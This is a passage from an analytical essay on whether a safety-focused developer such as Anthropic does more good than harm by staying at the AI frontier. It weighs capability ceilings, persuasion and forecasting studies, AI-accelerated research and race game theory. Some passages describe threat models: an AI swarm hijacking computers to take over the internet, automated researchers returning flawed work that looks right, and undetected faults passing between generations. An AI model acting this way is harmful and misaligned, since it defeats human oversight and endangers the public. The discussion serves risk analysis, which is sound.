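In slides that share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, Narayanan argues that the period of learning from the internet is over. If he is right, developers need another source of training data. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that models will learn from whatever data they can collect in the real world. That may be slower, because a model can read reports of a thousand experiments in less time than it takes to run one.

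Arbel and Tokson expect the ultimate limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. They point out that returns to scale are logarithmic, so developers have to multiply their computing power by the same factor for each further gain of the same size. If that factor is ten, the increase takes two and a half years at the recent growth rate for new computing capacity, 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 15 months at the sixfold rate of 2023.

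If progress depended on computing power alone, it should have slowed to about half its earlier pace. Instead, its pace nearly doubled on Epoch's index. Better training methods have presumably more than made up the difference, although growth in the industry's total capacity is only a rough guide to how much computing power goes into any one model. Capabilities would then level off only if developers also stopped finding better methods. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that there are strict speed limits on AI progress.

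The evidence for slow adoption is older. Narayanan's slides put AI use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, a figure that predates the models of 2026. In an O'Reilly article, he and Kapoor argue that the real bottleneck is changing workflows and learning new skills. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that we can infer little from it about the technology or about the world in 50 years. Slow adoption is also poor protection against misuse, because a criminal can use AI to break into a bank without waiting for the bank to change its workflows.

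### Tasks that depend on chance

If the stronger team wins 70% of football matches and luck decides the rest, even the best forecaster can beat someone who picks the winner 68% of the time by only two percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are close to such a limit in some important tasks, and they make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

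Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that the limit on forecasting accuracy varies a lot between questions. Sports results depend heavily on luck, but someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to say whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. People can also mistake the limit of their own methods for the limit of what is possible. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, human methods of predicting protein structure stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

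### What the persuasion experiments tested

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the stranger was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

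| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's extra effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

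The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached group. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

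These results suggest a ceiling. Across the groups, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in one short conversation, which few people would read. A better model might instead find claims that are more persuasive, but the experiments don't show how much that would add.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. The money was real, but giving a few pence to charity is very different from acting against one's own interests. The experiments therefore don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they weaken the idea behind it, that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be.

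The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Friends, or people speaking in person, might do better than strangers typing.

### What the forecasting contests tested

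*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters scored better on average than AI in four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though one of the margins could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), the forecasting platform that runs these contests, reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction. ForecastBench asks AI systems about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets. The institute found no statistically significant difference between several systems and the superforecasters, and one system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions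 for the first time. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams. *Not So Fast* also objects that AI systems may be copying the market. In earlier tests, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

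A limit set by chance would produce this pattern, since nobody can improve much on a price that already reflects almost everything knowable. AI systems that copied market prices would produce it too. Good Judgment describes a test of forecasts about American interest rates that favours the second explanation. The Financial Times found that an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. At least on interest rates, then, it was still possible to improve on the market's forecasts.

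In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the contest covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies calls such wins "more like exhibition results". He still thinks AI is now close to human performance but not to its own ceiling, because some of its faults, such as failing to read certain web pages, look easy to fix.

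AI has probably caught up with good individual forecasters on short-term questions. Nobody has tested it properly against teams of superforecasters, and it may still be worse at conditional questions, such as what a particular policy would do to crime. This doesn't refute the prediction, but the gap between AI and human forecasters has shrunk quickly. Even if forecasting does have a low ceiling, that is weak evidence that AI will be safe, because finding a flaw in software depends much less on luck than predicting an election does.

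### How a leader becomes one of many

Forecasting is also a small, early example of what happens when competitors' abilities converge. Jeffrey Liang won the September cup with a system he built in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million in total. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

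Forecasts have also become cheaper, though estimates differ. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten estimates that human forecasts cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks. Other AI companies sell to hedge funds and governments and probably charge much more than FutureSearch. These prices mostly show AI companies undercutting human forecasters, whereas at a plateau the companies would undercut one another.

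If the leading developer reaches a firm limit on capability, a competitor matches it about seven weeks later, assuming the recent typical gap holds. The leader can then no longer charge extra for having the best model, and it has no better one coming, so customers start to choose by price, speed and reliability. If the lag of recent months holds, an open-weight model matches the leader's after about four months. Outside researchers can then retrain that model and study its internals, and anyone with enough chips can sell access to it, which pushes prices down towards the cost of running it.

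Falling prices would hurt a company with large fixed costs. Anthropic's computing commitments, spread evenly over ten years, equal about 75% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. If prices halved, the company would have to sell 50% more than it does now just to cover those commitments. Cheaper AI would probably attract more use, but a company in this position would have less money for safety research that doesn't bring in revenue.

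The richest company could still stay slightly ahead for years if capabilities level off because the next step is so expensive, rather than because the methods themselves have reached a limit. Arbel and Tokson add that American developers might not have the advantage if electricity and industrial capacity become the limit. They also acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies can keep customers from treating their models as interchangeable.

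### A ceiling below the danger threshold

If progress stops before anyone can build a catastrophic system, the largest arguments for and against Anthropic's strategy no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would suit this world well, since they see no need to pause AI or ban open-weight models.

A careful company could still reduce ordinary harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The people who build and deploy the models therefore have to keep them accurate. The researchers also suggest that developers could gain political power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If capabilities leveled off and good open-weight models were available, developers would lose most of that power. A careful developer would also lose much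 of its ability to prevent abuse, because a campaign that wanted a chatbot to make false claims could use another model.

### A ceiling above the danger threshold

If the ceiling is higher than the danger threshold, the same convergence leaves many actors with dangerous systems. Arbel and Tokson compare this to the spread of nuclear technology, which eventually reached North Korea and Pakistan. Software would spread faster because copying it doesn't require scarce materials such as uranium.

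Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group with a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With n groups, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This is about 1% for ten groups, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. To make a thousand groups as safe as ten, defences would have to cut the chance for each group a hundredfold. By behaving well, the leader removes only one group from the total. It would contribute more earlier on, by showing defenders what the model can do and giving them time to prepare.

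That time is short. It begins when the leader crosses the threshold and ends when somebody releases an equivalent model without effective safeguards. Anthropic used about four months of it with Claude Mythos. Once an equivalent open-weight model is available, attackers can avoid the safeguards in the leader's product by using that model instead. Work that protects people whichever model attackers use, such as faster software repairs or screening of orders for dangerous DNA, remains useful.

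In his slides, Narayanan argues that trying to keep AI in few hands makes the eventual shock more sudden, because society doesn't get to adapt gradually. This is a persuasive objection to holding a capability back indefinitely. It is much weaker against a delay of a few months in which banks and software companies use the model to repair their systems, because they are adapting during the delay.

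### Influence that outlasts a lead

A leader can keep some influence after others catch up, and influence through laws lasts longest. California's SB 53, for example, would still require developers to publish safety policies if every model were equally good. Voluntary standards are more fragile, because companies with shrinking profits have a reason to drop them.

Expertise in testing models and securing data centres also lasts after progress stops, and regulators may need it more if hundreds of organisations are running dangerous systems. This is a reason to have skilled people somewhere, but they don't particularly need to work at the leading company, since METR and government institutes have such expertise too.

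Customer loyalty is harder to judge. When users complained about losing the personality of an older OpenAI model, Narayanan called such changes "a whole new switching cost", according to O'Reilly. People who have grown used to Claude might therefore stay with it even when an equally capable model is cheaper. Businesses probably care less about a model's personality.

A leader may also keep some influence because nobody knows yet that a plateau has begun. The highest score on Epoch's index stayed flat for the year that GPT-4 held it, just before progress sped up. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, but the highest score has since risen by 24 points. Six months into a real plateau, the index would be only seven points below its trend, and many observers would reasonably expect the next model to make up the difference.

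During those months, investors and governments would still treat the leader as likely to build whatever comes next. But competitors could erase its actual lead much sooner, since they need only weeks or months to catch up. A company that wanted to use its position to establish lasting rules would do best to act while it still looked like the leader, without waiting for proof that progress had stopped.

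### The break-even test under a low ceiling

The break-even test weighs the catastrophic risk a company removes against the risk it adds by shortening the time available for preparation. If the ceiling is below the danger threshold, both risks are zero, whether the company shortened that time by one month or twelve. The case for the company then rests on its products and its effect on ordinary harms. If there is a 10% chance that the ceiling is above the threshold, both risks are a tenth of what they would be if it were certain to be above, so the stakes are lower but the result of the test is the same.

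With a ceiling above the threshold, the company may both lose months of preparation, by speeding up the field, and add some, by holding a dangerous model back. The risk per month then appears on both sides and cancels out. Counting only this benefit, the company should take part if

chance of being first × months held back × value of each of those months > months of preparation lost

The value is relative to an ordinary month, which counts as 1. It could be well above 1, because defenders who can use the dangerous model know exactly what to repair. All the values below are invented except the waits of 1.6 months (the recent median lead) and four months (the wait for Mythos).

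| Chance of being first | Months held back | Value of each month | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1 | 0.3 months |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3 | 1 month |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 6 months |

In the third row, if each ordinary month counts for half a percentage point of risk, holding the model back removes 1.2 points on average. If the company has brought dangerous systems forward by two months, it has added one point and still does slightly more good than harm. At three months, it has added 1.5 points and should have stayed out, unless its research or its influence on the law offsets the remaining 0.3 points.

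The calculation assumes that any other developer in first place would release its model immediately. If others would also hold back for a month or two, the careful company adds less by being first. The case for it staying at the frontier then depends more on whether it persuaded the others to wait.

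## If capabilities keep rising

If the ceiling is high, the leading developer may use its own AI systems to turn a small lead into a large one, which could make a careful company either more useful or more dangerous.

### Why the ceiling might be high

On at least one task, AI progress didn't slow near human level, even though models learn largely from what people have written. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they can't be applied to real training runs, but Claude clearly went well past what a person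 can do in a working day.

The talk *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* estimates that the computing power used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms are comparably important to progress. AI systems might increasingly find those algorithms themselves.

Anthropic argues that AI models could advance AI research without having brilliant ideas. Breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and between them researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Models are already good at this kind of work. Anthropic accepts that progress could still level off, perhaps because more computing power and data can't produce a great researcher's judgement. It considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same rising curve so far.

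METR, which has less at stake, saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during its investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

### How AI could speed up its own development

In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build their successors without humans, but a weaker form begins when a model helps its developer write code and run experiments. The developer then finds improvements sooner and builds a better model, which helps even more.

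Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Suppose that a new generation of models makes research m times as fast, but the generation after it takes d times as much work. Then

time for the next generation = time for the last one × d / m

In this simple model, the feedback sustains itself when m is greater than d. Suppose the last generation took six months and d is 1.5. If m is 1.2, the next generation takes 7.5 months and the one after that more than nine, so progress slows despite AI's help unless the company adds people or chips. If m is 2, the next generation takes 4.5 months and the one after that 3.4. In the model, all future generations together would fit into 18 months. Experiments and chip factories take time, so this pattern would eventually break, but perhaps only after enormous gains.

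Work that AI can't speed up also holds m down. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast, Amdahl's law (a rule from computing) gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the limit would be five times the original speed. Anthropic has already met this kind of bottleneck, when its staff struggled to review code as fast as Claude wrote it. But the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI could do 95% of all the work, the limit would be 20 times.

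### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate from 130 research staff was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

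The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The employees had answered quickly, and doing individual tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make a whole company 12 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on the company as a whole. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR estimated Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, but that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share is right and the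 pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, it would have risen by only about 18% without AI's help, instead of 90%.

METR also gave reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. Its index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the acceleration could grow as AI takes over more of the research.

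Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude had finished that 26% instantly, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast, assuming the share corresponds to time and Claude helped with nothing else. Claude's help with work that people lead therefore probably matters more at present, which agrees with what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

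Also in September, a paper led by Tom Cunningham found that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with METR's result, because in the simple model above, AI could double the pace of research once and still leave m below d. Later progress would then also depend on people and chips.

Whether AI can do AI research without people depends partly on how well it judges what to try next. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed different models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it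 preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude had become better at avoiding people's mistakes, but it didn't have better judgement overall.

Some insiders expect the rest to follow soon. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

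### How three months could become fourteen

Even if leads stay as short as they have been, the capability gap widens as progress speeds up. Suppose a follower does everything the leader did, exactly three months later. If the leader's pace starts at 29 points a year on Epoch's index and doubles every year, the gap is about 7 points at first, 13 after one year and 27 after two. If five points still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the leader's models could after two years complete tasks about 40 times as long as the follower's could.

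A lead measured in months can also grow if only the leader's research speeds up. Suppose the leader improves by 29 points a year and the follower by 15. A three-month lead equals just under 4 points at the follower's pace. A year later the gap is nearly 18 points, and the follower would need about 14 months to reach the level the leader has by then.

This second calculation assumes that the follower doesn't have similar tools, which seems doubtful, since OpenAI is trying to automate research too. The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic's strategy makes little sense unless the company expects to gain a lead, and that it probably won't gain much of one while everyone else is racing to do the same thing. A leader could still widen its lead if its systems were the first to pass some threshold, such as doing research without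 waiting for people, but no company has yet shown that its systems can do this.

### What a larger lead would allow

A company with a large lead would have better tools for safety research than anyone else. Anthropic's automated researchers beat people at using a weak model to train a stronger one, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. More capable systems might find methods that transfer. Anthropic hopes that well-aligned models with good research judgement could discover solutions that people haven't reached, or halt development if they can't find any.

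The leader would also have more time. A company 14 months ahead could stop for a year and still be in front, which no frontier company can do now.

A safety-focused developer at the frontier might also gain influence in government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. Officials therefore need early warning, and much of the evidence is inside a few companies. For example, METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only because the company let it see results from unreleased models.

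A leading developer may also have more to offer in negotiations. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company far ahead could make this offer more attractive by agreeing to stop first, while the leaders could ignore an offer from a company far behind.

### How the leader could fail

The leading developer is also the first to run systems that nobody knows how to control. Unreleased models sped up Anthropic's research, and the company finished training three of them between July and October. In September, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. If Anthropic were ahead, it could be the first to have such a swarm on its own computers.

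Models that build their successors could also pass on faults. Anthropic worries that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of introducing a serious fault that no one detects. The chance of at least one such fault is about 18% after ten generations and 45% after thirty. If faster research produces thirty generations in the time ten used to take, people also have less time to inspect each one.

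Competitors can reduce the leader's lead by stealing or copying its models. A thief who takes a model that can do AI research gets the equivalent of a research team, so the better the leader's models become, the more they are worth stealing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company redacted much of METR's report partly because explaining the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Redaction protects the lead but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the leader is safe. Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, and limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

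If the leader keeps its advantage, it may gain too much power. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000. It warns that the same systems could let a government watch its whole population, or let someone run influence operations on a scale no human team could match. If one company had such systems long before the rest, a few founders would hold much of that power. A government might listen to them carefully, but it might also take control of the company.

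Finally, the faster capabilities rise, the more progress a developer gives up by pausing. A six-week pause loses about 3 points of progress at 29 points a year, but about 13 points at four times that pace. Anthropic points out that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Its experimental wait before using a new model for capability research is only 14 days, which may show how strong the pressure to keep going already is. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes that recursive self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

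*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* raises the practical problem that a company that wants to slow down may struggle to find harmless work for all its capabilities researchers. Anthropic's recent transfers to safety work suggest that a company can find such work for at least some of them.

### Why alignment difficulty matters most

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz traces many disagreements about slowing down to different expectations of how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. But two people who expect fast, far-reaching progress could still disagree about whether a careful company should lead, perhaps because they differ on how hard alignment is.

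If alignment is easy, most competent developers would build systems that do what they are told. There would then be few accidents for a careful leader to prevent, and the main question would be who controls the systems and what those people order the systems to do. A leader's trustworthiness would therefore matter much more than its skill at alignment.

If alignment is hard but achievable, a lead could matter enormously, provided that AI speeds up safety research enough. Suppose a leader has three months to spare before the next company reaches the danger threshold. The work it can fit into that time, measured at today's pace, is

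months of safety work = months of lead × speed-up of safety research

AI has to make safety research eight times as fast if two years of work remain, 40 times as fast if ten years remain, and 120 times as fast if 30 years remain. By Amdahl's law, a 40-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 2.5% of the work can't be sped up. Work that depends on slow experiments or on people checking the results could easily exceed that share.

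These calculations also depend on the leader being able to trust its automated researchers. In the hardest case it can't, because the systems might return flawed work that looks right, and the company would have to rely on them most when it understood them least. Anthropic admits that people might be unable to build the tools they would need to see how the situation was developing. The leader's remaining influence would come from showing others the danger and persuading them to stop, and access to another developer's models might be nearly as useful for that as having the most capable models itself.

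If the ceiling is high, being at the frontier is therefore most useful when alignment is hard but achievable, as in Anthropic's intermediate scenario. Even then, it helps only if developers automate safety research as quickly as capability research, and Chen and colleagues worried that they might not.

### The payoff from leading

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to explain why someone might race even when the expected result is disastrous. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work people do). The first to deploy pays a cost (I). If its system is safe, it wins a prize (V) and the other player gets nothing. If its system is unsafe, both players suffer damage (D).

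Let p be the chance that the leader's system is safe, and q the chance that the rival's would be, both as the leader judges them. The leader's expected payoff from deploying first is pV − (1 − p)D − I. If the rival deploys first instead, the would-be leader expects −(1 − q)D, since it wins nothing but still suffers if the rival's system fails. The difference between the two is the incentive to lead:

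incentive to lead = pV − I + D(p − q)

The table uses invented values, with I at 20 and q at 0.7 throughout. A large prize and large damage represent a high ceiling, and small ones represent a low ceiling. The last column shows the sum of both players' payoffs if the would-be leader deploys first.

| Case | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Incentive to lead | Both players' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
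| V = 100, D = 200, p = 0.8 | 20 | −60 | 80 | −20 |
| V = 100, D = 200, p = 0.7 | −10 | −60 | 50 | −70 |
| V = 10, D = 20, p = 0.8 | −16 | −6 | −10 | −20 |

A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has a strong incentive to lead if the ceiling is high, but if the ceiling is low, the prize doesn't cover the cost. Under a high ceiling, the player's incentive is 80 if it thinks it is safer and 50 if it thinks it is no safer. Of that difference of 30, 10 comes from a better chance of winning the prize and 20 from D(p − q), the value of keeping a more dangerous rival from going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium".

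The second row is an example of what Tan calls the "suicide region". The player expects to lose 10 by leading and 60 by following, so it leads. If p and q are both 0.7 and D is 200, leading is better than following whenever the prize is worth more than about 29, but the player expects to gain from leading only if the prize is worth more than about 114. Doubling the damage raises the second threshold to 200 and leaves the first unchanged, because a player that follows suffers the same damage if its rival's system fails. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a side that does not fire can expect to survive.

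The saviour premium gives developers who fear AI a reason to race. In the first row, doubling D to 400 raises the incentive to lead from 80 to 100. Tan cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as examples of companies that justify their speed by claiming to be safer or better for the world than their rivals. All three can act on the belief that they are the safest, even though at most one of them can be right.

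### Why the incentive doesn't measure the benefit

The formula compares leading with following for one player, so it doesn't show whether leading is good for the world. The two players together lose 20 in both the first and third rows, although the incentive to lead is 80 in one and −10 in the other.

If the rival deployed first under a high ceiling, the two players would together lose 70. So if somebody is certain to deploy, the world is better off when the safer player goes first, which is the replacement argument. But if neither player deploys, the total is zero, which is better than the total when either player deploys first. At least with these numbers, a player that can bring about a halt should do that instead of leading.

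The leader may also be wrong about itself. If it believes p is 0.8 but the truth is 0.6, the players together lose 120 when it leads and 70 when its supposedly reckless rival leads. These totals also exclude everyone else, who would suffer in any catastrophe and might share in the benefits.

Tan suggests changing the incentives by guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. With p and q at 0.7 and D at 200, a binding promise of about 43% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before it was worthwhile for both players together. Tan also suggests making each developer put up a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. For full deterrence, the deposit would have to be twice the damage of a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but Tan thinks a smaller one would still help. Monitoring could calm the early part of a race by showing that nobody is close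 to deploying, but near the end it could lead a player that saw it was about to lose to deploy an unsafe system at once.

### When winning matters less

The winner's advantage is how much more the first developer gains than those who follow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls it W and lets it range from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything. In the paper's model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that does harm C to each state.

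Unlike Tan's players, a state in this model can reduce the danger by holding back, because if it still wins, it wins safely. Pausing is therefore its better choice when C is large enough. The table gives this threshold for C for two equally capable states, calculated from the model's formulas with the low technological uncertainty (0.1) that Roussel and colleagues use in one example.

| Winner's advantage, W | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
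|---|---|---|
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Any C | C above 2.0 |

States have less reason to race as W shrinks. When the winner takes everything, a catastrophe has to be almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good before a state will pause alone. When W is 0.3, it only has to be twice as bad, and each state is willing to pause whenever the other does.

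A lead changes who is willing to pause. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, with W at 1 and C at 3. The leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the rival would race, hoping to overtake while the leader paused. If W fell to 0.5, the rival would pause too. A careful leader may therefore achieve more by making victory less valuable, for instance by promising to share the benefits, than by extending its lead.

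A low ceiling tends to make W small because followers soon catch up. A high ceiling can make W large, but if rivals copy quickly or the leader shares its gains, W could stay small however capable AI becomes.

The model treats each state as one decision-maker that chooses once, and the results apply to companies only by analogy. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until people can do it safely. Others can check the mathematics regardless of who wrote it, but the case for a pause depends on values of W and C that nobody can measure.

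### The break-even test with larger stakes

Larger stakes increase both sides of the break-even test, so they don't by themselves give careful companies a reason to be at the frontier, though people who expect a high ceiling sometimes treat them as one. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, each percentage point of risk matters ten times as much, whether a company prevents it or adds it.

The sign depends on the probabilities, and so largely on how hard alignment is. The next table assumes that the company reduces the world's preparation time by three months. All the values are invented.

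| Alignment | Risk removed | Risk added per lost month | Total risk added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 points | 0.05 points | 0.15 points | 0.15 points safer |
| Hard but achievable | 6 points | 1 point | 3 points | 3 points safer |
| Out of reach for decades | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 1 point more dangerous |

In the last row, a lost month adds less risk than in the row above because one more month of research wouldn't solve the problem. It still adds some because governments would have less time to agree on a halt. The company removes little risk because its careful methods probably fail too. A catastrophe ten times worse would multiply the harm or benefit in every row by ten but wouldn't turn harm into benefit.

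A high ceiling can change whether the company does more good than harm, because it can change the probabilities themselves. The company may remove more risk if its lead grows and its models speed up safety research. But each lost month may also add more risk if research is accelerating. In the middle row, the company does more harm than good if each lost month adds more than two points of risk. Gan's model implies roughly two points per month when three companies race.
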